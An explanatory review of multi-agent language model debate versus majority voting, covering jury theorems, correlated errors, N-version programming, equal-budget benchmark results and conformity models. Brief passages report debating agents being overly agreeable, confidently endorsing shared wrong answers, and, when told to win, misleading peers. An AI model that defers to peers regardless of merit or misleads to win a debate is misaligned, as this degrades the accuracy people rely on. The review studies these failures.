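# Conformity and Shared Wrong Answers in Multi-Agent Language Model Debate

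## What is multi-agent debate, and why was it expected to help?

Multi-agent debate is a procedure for getting one answer from several language models, or from several copies of the same model. Each model or copy is called an agent and has its own prompt and context. The agents answer a question alone, read each other's answers, and then answer again, for one or more rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the usual form of the procedure. Anyone who can send a model text and read its reply can run a debate, because the procedure needs no access to the model's internals.

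The idea of multi-agent debate came from how careful people check their work. A student who finds the area of a triangle by two methods and gets the same answer has more reason to trust it. A biographer consults several sources for each date and looks harder at the dates on which they differ. In a debate, several agents take the place of the methods or sources. The analogy is loose in an important way, because a biographer's sources may have separate origins, whereas copies of one model all learned from the same text.

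The word "debate" also refers to a different procedure, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In it, two AI systems argue before a human judge to help a person supervise systems whose work she could not check unaided. The two systems are not meant to reach a shared answer.

### The procedure

A debate opens with a blind round, in which every agent answers the same question without seeing the others' replies. The agents usually include their reasoning. Software then copies each agent's reply into the next prompt of all the others. For school mathematics, Du and colleagues list the other solutions in the prompt and ask for an answer "using the solutions from other agents as additional information". Each agent then keeps or changes its answer. The software can repeat this exchange any number of times, and at the end it usually takes the most common final answer.

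*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) sorts later variants of debate by who the agents are, who sees whose output, and how the group settles on one answer. Some systems give the agents roles, such as critic or summariser, or mix models from different companies. Most end with a majority vote, a judge agent that picks the answer, or a consensus, which Tillmann defines as no agent disagreeing with the proposed answer. Almost all also limit the number of rounds, since agents that never agree would otherwise debate forever.

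Suppose three copies of a model are asked what a coat cost before a 20 percent reduction brought its price to 80 dollars. In the blind round, the first agent writes, "The sale price is 80 percent of the old price, and 80 divided by 0.8 is 100. The answer is 100." The second writes, "Twenty percent of 80 is 16, and 80 plus 16 is 96. The answer is 96." The third does the same calculation as the second in different words and also gets 96. Each agent then reads the other two replies. The first now writes, "Both other solutions add back the 16 dollars. Having reviewed them, I agree that the answer is 96." The other two repeat their answers, and the group returns 96 by three votes to none.

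The right answer was 100, since a coat at 96 dollars less 20 percent costs 76.80 rather than 80. A vote on the blind answers would also have returned 96, so the debate did not replace a correct result with a wrong one. But it removed the two-to-one split, which was the only outward sign that something was wrong. If the second and third agents had taken 20 percent off their own figure, they would have found 76.80, dropped 96 and joined the first agent, giving a correct result that no vote on the blind answers could have produced. Debate was attractive mainly because one agent with a good argument can win over a mistaken majority, since the others see the argument as well as the answer.

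### The first results

Du and colleagues ran their main tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, with three agents and two rounds of debate. On a hundred arithmetic expressions of six numbers each, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents that did not talk to each other got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On a hundred problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the same three methods got 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%.

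The gain on arithmetic is large, but debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is weak evidence, because the margin of error on each figure is about as wide as the gap. Debate also used more answers, since the vote counted three and every round of debate adds three more. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later found that debate did worse than voting on GSM8K when both methods got the same number of answers.

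Debate also did better than a single agent on factual tasks. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8% on short biographies of computer scientists, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Du and colleagues left out the voting comparison for these tasks because, they said, individual replies are hard to compare. That reason is fair for biographies but harder to accept for MMLU, where every answer is a letter from A to D.

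The most interesting claim in "Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" is that a group of models can all start out wrong and still reach the right answer. In one problem, a 200-gigabyte download runs at 2 gigabytes a minute. At 40%, a forced restart interrupts it for 20 minutes, and the download must then begin again from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. The problem comes from a set of 20, of which Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17. The set is small, but such cases show what debate can offer beyond voting, which cannot produce an answer that nobody gave.

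In the same experiments, Du and colleagues found their agents "relatively 'agreeable'", and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. Prompts that encouraged an agent to hold on to its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. The groups nearly always converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then affirmed with full confidence, citing their agreement with one another.

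### Voting without talk

The obvious alternative to debate uses a single model and no conversation. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had described it the year before. Researchers prompt the model to reason step by step, draw many replies to the same question with some randomness in the choice of words, and take the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The paper calls this self-consistency, though "sample-and-vote" is a plainer name. It requires answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

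Wang and colleagues argued that majority voting helps because a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one correct answer, while mistaken reasoning is less likely to reach the same answer twice. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single reply in which it always picked the likeliest next word, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled replies per question. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the reply did no better than a plain count. The best weighted version reached 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong replies.

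In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter is right with the same probability *p* and that their errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty.

Take five agents, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

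- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These sum to 0.837, so the group is right 83.7% of the time. Three such agents would reach 78.4% and nine would reach 90.1%.

Larger groups do better when each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half. Suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. In such a close group, the chance that they correct a wrong majority is (1 − *p*) × *p*², and the chance that they overturn a right one is *p* × (1 − *p*)². With *p* at 0.7, these are 0.147 and 0.063, so the newcomers help more often than they hurt. If *p* is below one half, the reverse is true, and every added pair makes the group less accurate.

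Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers, which makes voting more effective. If wrong answers scatter, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Google's LaMDA-137B got only 17.1% of GSM8K right with a single reply, but 27.7% with voting. When there are two possible answers and each voter does no better than chance, adding voters doesn't improve accuracy. On one such task, whether a coin lies heads up after a few flips, the smaller model UL2-20B scored 50.4% with a single reply and 50.5% with voting.

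### Isolated agents and independent errors

Condorcet's result assumes that voters are independent, a word people use for two different conditions. Agents are isolated if they do not communicate. Their errors are statistically independent if one agent's mistake does not change the probability that another is also wrong. The 83.7% accuracy for five agents requires statistical independence, which isolation does not guarantee. If the agents always err on the same questions, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single agent, and accuracy stays at 70% however many agents vote.

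*Jury Theorems* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that jurors' errors are independent because the jurors are isolated from each other. A convincing liar on the witness stand will mislead most jurors even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. Shared evidence, concepts and methods all push votes in the same direction. Copies of one model have many such influences in common, since they have the same training and usually the same prompt.

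Voting can lose most of its benefit even when isolated agents don't share every mistake. Suppose that two thirds of a set of two-option questions are easy, so each agent gets them right 90% of the time, and the remaining third contain a trap, so each agent gets them right only 30% of the time. Each agent averages 70%. If the agents answer each question independently, without communicating, a majority of five is right on 99.1% of the easy questions and 16.3% of the traps, or 71.5% overall. Voting adds only 1.5 percentage points because the agents find the same questions hard. How closely real models resemble this example depends on the models and the task, and has to be measured.

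### Redundancy and the rule against conferring

Engineers ran into the same difficulty long before language models. They used redundancy, which means doing the same job more than once and comparing the results. If two results differ, something is wrong, and with three the majority can also outvote the faulty one. This works well for hardware, where parts break at random. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, explains that it fails for software because a copy of a program has every bug of the original. In his remedy, N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished versions run side by side and vote. He traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended giving a calculation to "separate and independent computers", preferably with different methods.

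Avizienis's rules forbid direct contact between the teams. He uses the term "fault leak" for any link through which one team's mistake could reach another, such as casual conversation, e-mail, a flawed manual or a faulty compiler that two teams both use. A team with a question writes to a coordinating team, which answers that team alone or all of them. The coordinators keep every message so that if two versions later turn out to share a bug, someone can look for the leak. Because every team works from the same specification, an ambiguity in it can still lead isolated teams into related mistakes.

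Writing programs in isolation did not make their errors independent. The reliability gain from multi-version programming depends on separately written programs failing independently, as Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran them all on a million simulated inputs. The versions failed together so often that independence could be rejected at the 99% confidence level. When Avizienis and his former students blamed loose procedure, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had enforced isolation in the same way as their critics. Some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and every correlated failure involved versions from both universities.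 The bugs often looked unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs.

The figures in that reply also show how much redundancy helps when errors are partly shared. A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a group of three, voting, failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the versions had failed independently at the same rate, the vote would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs in a million. Voting therefore cut failures about seventeenfold, rather than the nearly five hundredfold expected under independence.

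Cost mostly limited N-version programming to safety-critical systems. Interest has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), for example, a language model rewrote 30 functions from real C programs, producing 234 variants that a formal checker proved equivalent to the originals. Running several variants together protects against bugs in the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, but not against mistakes in the original function, because the checker accepts only variants that behave the same way as the original.

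Agents in a multi-agent debate work in isolation, as Avizienis's rules require, only in the first round. After that, the software sends every agent's reasoning, sound or not, to all the others. The N-version engineers kept their teams apart because they feared that teams would pass on mistakes, even though this meant one team could not correct another. Debate's designers accept that risk because they expect agents to pass on corrections more often than errors.

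## Does debate beat the same number of independent answers?

Three agents that each answer a question and then revise twice produce nine answers. If their final vote beats a single answer from one agent, the gain may come from the discussion or simply from having nine answers to count. Comparing the debate with a majority vote over nine answers from isolated agents separates the two explanations. This equal-budget comparison gives both methods the same number of answers, or the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

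Whether debate comes out ahead can depend on the baseline. If voters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, as in Condorcet's model, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority vote of nine 90.1%. A debate that generated nine answers and reached 84% accuracy would beat a single agent by 14 points and a vote of three by almost 6, but it would lose to a vote of nine by about 6.

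Many published comparisons test debate against a single agent, the easiest baseline to beat. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debate in the style of Du and colleagues beat a single agent on most datasets and models, whether that agent answered directly or step by step. Debate could still do worse than a vote among the same number of independent answers. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, reports that researchers have settled on one narrow design out of habit, and leaves benchmarks that account for cost to future work.

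### The first equal-budget tests

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate with a vote over the same number of independent answers on GSM8K, using the same prompts as Du and colleagues and an early version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100 to reduce noise. A single answer scored 76.7%, and a vote over three scored 82.5%. After one exchange, when the three agents had written six answers in total, debate scored 83.2%, while a vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%. After a second exchange, which brought the total to nine answers, debate scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

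Debate still scored slightly higher than the three-answer vote that Du and colleagues had used. But every three extra independent answers raised the vote's score by almost three points, while the second exchange did not improve the debate's score. The vote's five-point lead on 1,319 problems is well outside the margin of error, though it comes from one model and one dataset. Huang and colleagues describe debate as another way to find the answer that many attempts agree on, except that the model does the voting.

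*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. It compared three debate systems, including that of Du and colleagues, with a single agent, sample-and-vote and two other ways of combining answers. No method scored highest on every dataset. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of Du and colleagues' debate scored 64%, against 60% for sample-and-vote and 65% for Medprompt, which pools several answers without debate. On the clinical questions in MMLU, sample-and-vote scored highest at 78%, and the same debate system scored 73%.

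These scores are each method's best across many settings, which favours methods with more settings to try. When Smit and colleagues instead chose the settings using other datasets of the same kind, sample-and-vote and Medprompt scored highest on the medical datasets. On the non-medical datasets, only sample-and-vote and one debate system did better than a single agent.

That debate system, Multi-Persona, pairs an "angel" agent with a "devil" agent that disputes its answer, and a judge decides. It had the lowest scores on MedQA because the devil objected to correct answers too. Smit and colleagues then added a line to the prompt telling the agents to agree with each other a given percentage of the time. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst method on MedQA to the best. They chose the 90% setting using 376 questions that they describe as a subset of MedQA and then tested it on the full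 set, so the tuning probably inflated its score. On 50 arithmetic puzzles built to mislead, accuracy fell as agreement rose. The 90% setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B, whereas a vote over independent answers has no agreement setting to tune.

Debate did no better in early tests that counted tokens instead of answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of seven strategies on models from Mistral-7B to GPT-4, with a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 input and output tokens per question. Sample-and-vote beat the other six, including debate, and used less of the budget.

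### Twenty-three small models

In September 2026, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng published a much larger test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, with more than 5,500 debates and controls on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models range from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, but most have fewer than 30 billion. The researchers chose small models partly because large ones already answer nearly every question on these benchmarks correctly, which leaves little room for debate to improve on them.

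Each debate had three agents and three rounds. The control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Both methods answered the same 100 questions per task. CSQA, in the last row below, is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. The figures are average accuracy across the 23 models, in percent.

| Task | One agent | Debate (nine answers) | Vote over nine isolated answers |
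|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CSQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CSQA, but it did not beat a majority vote over nine independent answers. The two methods did not differ significantly on arithmetic, GSM8K or MMLU, and the vote was 2.3 points ahead on CSQA (p = 0.011). This fits the claim by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) that majority voting accounts for most of debate's gain.

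Even the gain over one agent may overstate the benefit of debate. Instead of peers' replies, the single agent got a prompt to double-check its own answer, and Huang and colleagues had found that such self-checks usually lower accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests the procedure lost or damaged some of its answers.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Ten teams, each made of three different models, averaged 84.6% accuracy when they voted on their independent answers. They reached 87.2% after one exchange and stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over three more rounds. On CSQA, they peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% by the fifth round. The first exchange also doubled the number of answers from three to six, so this experiment doesn't show whether reading peers' replies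 helped more than three more independent answers would have.

The agents did correct one another during debate. Beneficial revisions occurred in 7.6% of agent-question pairs, and harmful ones in 4.0%. But sampling nine independent answers was at least as accurate as debate for the same amount of generated text.

Debate did not beat voting when teams mixed models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the gap was 0.93 points. Combining models was still useful: in 19 cases, a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points, with an average gain of 13.5 points. In the same cases, voting beat the best member by 16.4 points.

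Debate did beat voting in some comparisons, by 0.44 points in teams made only of strong models and by 2.8 points on MMLU in one kind of five-agent team. With so many comparisons, a few such wins could arise by chance.

Ferreira and colleagues also found two faults in their own set-up that biased the results in opposite directions. One arose because each round of debate adds to the text that agents must read. For five models that reason at length, that text filled the context window, the most text a model can process at once. The agents then returned blank answers, which the scoring software counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers enlarged the window and by 0.06 afterwards.

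The other fault favoured debate, which seemed to lead voting by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking, so many independent answers were cut off, while a debater in a later round could start from a peer's answer. With a limit ten times higher, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%. Gaps of two or three points in other studies could easily come from similar faults, in either direction.

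### What reading costs

Comparing debate with an equal number of independent answers favors debate, because debaters also have to read. In the 23-model study, debate and voting produced almost the same number of tokens, with a ratio of 1.06 to 1. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting when the tokens agents read are included, and it took 1.6 times as long to run.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, worked out what happens when reading and reasoning must share one fixed window. Let *W* be the number of tokens in each agent's window, *q* the length of the question, *c* a small fixed overhead, *n* the number of agents and *m* the length of one agent's message. The room left for reasoning is

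*g* = *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1) × *m*.

Suppose the context window holds 2,000 tokens, the question and overhead take 200, and each message takes 300. In a five-agent debate, each agent must read the other four agents' messages, which take 1,200 tokens, so it has 600 left for reasoning, while an agent answering independently has 1,800.

In this model, debate beats independent answers only if reading peers raises an agent's accuracy by more than the lost room lowers it. Suppose an agent's ceiling, its accuracy with unlimited room, is 80%, and that an isolated agent reaches 95% of that ceiling while a debater reaches 85%. The isolated agent is then right 76% of the time and the debater 68%. The debater would need a ceiling of more than 89% to catch up. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether reading a peer raises the ceiling in four pairings of model and task, and found small changes in both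 directions.

They then compared debate with voting at 980 combinations of window size and group size, using five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of these combinations. Under a stricter statistical test, voting was clearly ahead in 57%, debate was clearly ahead in 0.5%, and neither was in the rest.

The 93% depends on how many of the windows were small. With 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by about 14 excluding cases where debaters had almost no room to reason. With 6,000 tokens, the lead was under one point, and for one model on GSM8K it stayed near zero up to 32,000. Many current models have far larger windows, so the theory mostly predicts a tie for them, with debate costing more to run.

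### A budget at which discussion may pay

The best evidence in favor of discussion at equal compute comes from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared sample-and-vote, debate and mixture-of-agents on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer, a new set of agents reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a last agent combines the results. Unlike debaters, these agents do not carry the whole conversation forward from one set to the next.

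One answer per question scored 64.3%. When each method could use up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer, the best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at 16, the largest size tested. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend sample-and-vote when computing time is at most three times that of one answer. Mixture-of-agents achieved most of its gain with about five times the computing time of one answer.

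They also found that adding agents to a debate works better than adding rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of agents up to four and then fell, and the best debates had only two rounds.

Debate leads voting by 1.3 points, but the margin of error on each score is about three points. Mixture-of-agents has a larger lead that fits a pattern across several settings, so it is more believable, though it is also within that margin. Ferreira and colleagues tested their 23 models on MMLU-Pro and found that voting beat debate by 2.0 points. Debate and voting may therefore be within a couple of points of each other on this benchmark, with the leader depending on the model and the set-up.

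Wunderlich and colleagues' use of estimated running time to measure resource use also matters. By their formulas, a model takes more than ten times as long to write a token as to read one, so debate's heavy reading added little to the total. Their agents also had separate contexts, so reading a peer's reply did not use up room for reasoning, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues. Debate would compare less favourably for a user who pays for every token read or whose models have small context windows.

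Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, defend debate on different grounds. They blame poor results on incentives, arguing that agents told to win will mislead and agents told to agree will drop useful objections. A version that rewards honest and informative messages was better at finding errors than earlier forms of debate. This shows that one debate procedure can beat another, but not that debate beats a vote using the same amount of compute.

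### Telling useful debates from harmless ones

Even if debate and voting tie on average, they may succeed on different questions, so a system that could predict when debate would help could beat both. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested whether a vote that takes little compute can show when a debate is worth holding.

They compared a single answer, a vote of three, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, and allowed each method to write at most 960 tokens per question. They used two models of 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3. The test questions were 150 problems from GSM8K and 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require the model to combine facts from several passages.

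On MuSiQue, debate scored 43.7% and voting 40.3% with Llama, while debate scored 47.0% and voting 49.0% with Ministral. On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with voting and 60.7% with debate. Each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer, which may explain much of that gap, as Nguyen and colleagues' theory would predict. Debate's lead with Llama on MuSiQue does not show that it wins at an equal token budget, because debates there generated several times as many tokens as voting did.

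For Llama on MuSiQue, debate corrected 47 wrong votes and spoiled 37 right ones. Hu and colleagues sorted these cases by how far the three votes had agreed:

| Three isolated votes | Questions | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate did almost no harm when all three votes differed, partly because only about 12 of those 74 votes were right to begin with. In the other two groups, debate corrected about as many votes as it made wrong.

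Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but misses most of the cases where it is useful. They say that 66% of the useful debates followed votes that were unanimous and wrong, but by their own counts the share is 36%, or 17 of the 47 corrections. It reaches 66% only if two-against-one votes are included. Even so, a rule that calls a debate only when all three votes differ would miss 31 of the 47 corrections.

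That rule gained 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral over the best single method, but both gains are within the margin of error. Always choosing correctly between voting and debate would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points. These are the study's most promising figures for debate, but so far nobody has shown how to achieve more than a small part of those gains with little computation.

### Independent attempts at programming problems

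The same budget question applies to agents that work alone for many steps. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared ways of spending up to two dollars, or 50 model calls, on each of 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. One method repeatedly generated complete solutions, starting fresh each time. Another used a single agent that wrote, ran and debugged code in a terminal, and a third split the money among three such agents. Fresh attempts solved more problems for the same money and for the same number of calls with every model tested, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

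They explain this with a formula. If one attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, the best method has the highest value of −ln(1 − *p*) / *c*. Suppose a single call costs 5 cents and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent costs a dollar and succeeds 50% of the time. A dollar buys 20 calls, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, which is higher than the agent's 50%.

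Codeforces checks each program, so one correct attempt in 20 was enough in these experiments. Debate usually has no such checker, and in a vote without one, a right answer that appears only twice in 20 attempts will probably lose. More attempts also don't help when *p* is zero, meaning the model never finds the key idea in a fresh attempt. In that case, only a different kind of work, such as testing code or reading another agent's argument, could succeed.

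### From small models to frontier models

No equal-budget comparison of debate and voting described here used the strongest models of 2026, so whether the two still tie on those models is an open question. The debate tests ran on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and open models mostly under 30 billion parameters. Smit and colleagues tried GPT-4, and Dong and Shigida tested o3, but on solo agents rather than debate. Debate needs an equal-budget comparison at any model size, because a stronger model also gains from extra attempts on questions it sometimes gets right.

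Some results suggest that strong models gain more from discussion. In the 23-model study, debate significantly beat voting only in mixed teams of strong models, while teams with two weak members and one middling one lost 2.9 points by debating. The three Qwen3.5 models, all fairly strong for their size, also scored an average of 3 points higher with debate than with voting across GSM8K, MMLU and CSQA. But on GSM8K, voting over nine of their answers did worse than a single agent, which should rarely happen. A limit on thinking, like the one that distorted the GPQA results, may explain this.

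Other results favor independent answers. Reasoning models already use thousands of tokens to check their own work before they answer, and Ferreira and colleagues found that long private reasoning followed by a vote was the strongest method in their tests. Debate between such models also makes prompts very long. When three agents could each think for up to 40,000 tokens, the prompts in the third round exceeded 100,000 tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their study.

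The benchmarks are also an obstacle. Several small models already score 96% to 98% on GSM8K, so a frontier model would have almost no room to improve there. Harder questions with short, checkable answers would allow a fair test, but much of the work people want from frontier models has no short answer to count.

The closest test of such work is the 23-model study's biography task, in which a panel of judge models checked each claim about 40 computer scientists against a reference article. Of the claims the judges could verify, 54.6% were correct when one agent wrote alone, 55.6% after debate, and 64.6% across nine isolated biographies. There was no vote, because essays have no majority answer. The scoring pooled claims from all nine isolated drafts but only three debate drafts, so an unusually bad draft had less effect on the isolated score. This probably explains some of the nine-point lead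 over debate, and a user who needs one biography would still have to choose or combine the drafts.

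## Why can a discussion leave a group no more accurate?

Debaters can read one another's arguments, yet in most equal-budget comparisons they did no better than isolated agents whose answers went to a vote. Several researchers have proposed mathematical explanations, which differ in detail but agree that when agents move towards each other's answers, the group becomes more accurate only if agents adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones.

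### Copying a peer and copying the majority

In a hypothetical example, five agents answer a two-option question without seeing each other's answers, and each is independently right 70% of the time. As in Condorcet's model, a majority vote on their answers is right 83.7% of the time.

Suppose the agents now talk but cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. One at a time, they copy the answer of a randomly chosen peer until all five agree. At each step, the number of correct agents is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so its expected value never changes. If three agents start out right, the expected number stays at three. Since the copying stops only when all five or none are right, all five must end up right in 60% of cases.

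The alternative is for every agent to adopt the majority's answer. The table compares the two rules.

| Agents right at the start | How often this happens | Chance of a correct consensus, copying random peers | Chance of a correct consensus, copying the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 80% | 100% |
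| 5 | 16.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all starts | | 70% | 83.7% |

With random copying, the consensus is right 70% of the time, which is no better than one agent alone and 13.7 points worse than the blind vote. Copying the majority raises each agent's accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, but the blind vote reaches the same 83.7% by counting the first answers, without any discussion.

### Belief as an urn of coloured balls

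Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, developed a more general version of this argument. They describe an agent's belief about a question as a list of positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, one for each possible answer, with answer 1 the correct one. To respond, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. The α values fix its centre and spread. The agent then picks an answer according to those probabilities. The random draws reflect the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. On average, the agent gives the correct answer with probability

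*p* = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K).

After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's α for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, prescribes this update for someone who treats every reply as an independent draw from the same source.

An agent's belief behaves like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds seven red balls for the correct answer and three blue balls for a wrong one, so *p* is 70%. Five agents with identical urns each draw a ball, note its colour and put it back. Each agent then adds five balls to its urn, in the colours the group drew. If four were red, the belief rises to 11/15, or 73.3%, and if two were red, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. On average 3.5 are red, so the average belief stays at (7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5), or 70%.

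Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Whatever has happened so far, its expected next value equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but the gambler cannot expect to gain by playing longer.

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from round to round, if it always equals the average belief of the agents whose replies it reads, itself included. This condition holds when all agents start with the same belief and read one another's replies, which is how they model a same-model group in ordinary debate. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own earlier answers. It can fail when agents read different sets of replies, such as when three agents are arranged in a line and read only their neighbours. If the agents start with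 different beliefs but all read one another, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale, provided that the α values add up to the same total for every agent.

The theorem covers each agent's accuracy but not the final vote's, and the vote can get worse while each agent remains 70% accurate. In the urn example, all five agents hold the same altered urn after one exchange, so their errors are correlated. A vote on their second answers is right 82.6% of the time, about one percentage point less than a vote on their first answers.

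The urn model's result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that agents take in only which answers their peers gave, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one ball to the urn. The second is that every reply counts equally, although unequal weights do not always change the result. A later paper, *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026), found that agents deferred to their peers far more often than they favoured their own answers. But counting each peer's reply as two balls and the agent's own as one would still leave the expected belief at 70%, because the extra weight falls on right and wrong replies alike. The expected belief would change only if right replies tended to get more or less weight than wrong ones.

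### Debate against voting on seven sets of questions

Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models. The seven test sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and judgements of which of two replies is more helpful or harmless. Debate took three forms: every agent read all the others, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent combined the replies. The vote used for comparison counted only the five opening answers, so debate used more computation. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the first form.

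| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote over five blind answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

With Qwen, voting led overall only because of the arithmetic test set, where it scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six test sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. Debate did better on some test sets, such as CSQA with Qwen, but its 2.7-point lead there is within the margin of error for 300 questions.

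Results were similar with larger models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and at most 94.0% by debating. With three copies of GPT-4, debate beat voting by 0.7 points on CSQA, while voting tied or led by up to one point on the other three datasets tested.

How the software extracted the agents' answers affected measured accuracy more than debate did. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's lead under the first method may therefore have come from replies that the software misread.

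Two other rules pushed agents towards the previous round's majority. Under one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's. Under the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, with Qwen averages between 74% and 76%, but neither reached the vote's 76.9%. We would expect this from the copying example, since agents that follow the majority can at best reproduce the vote's result.

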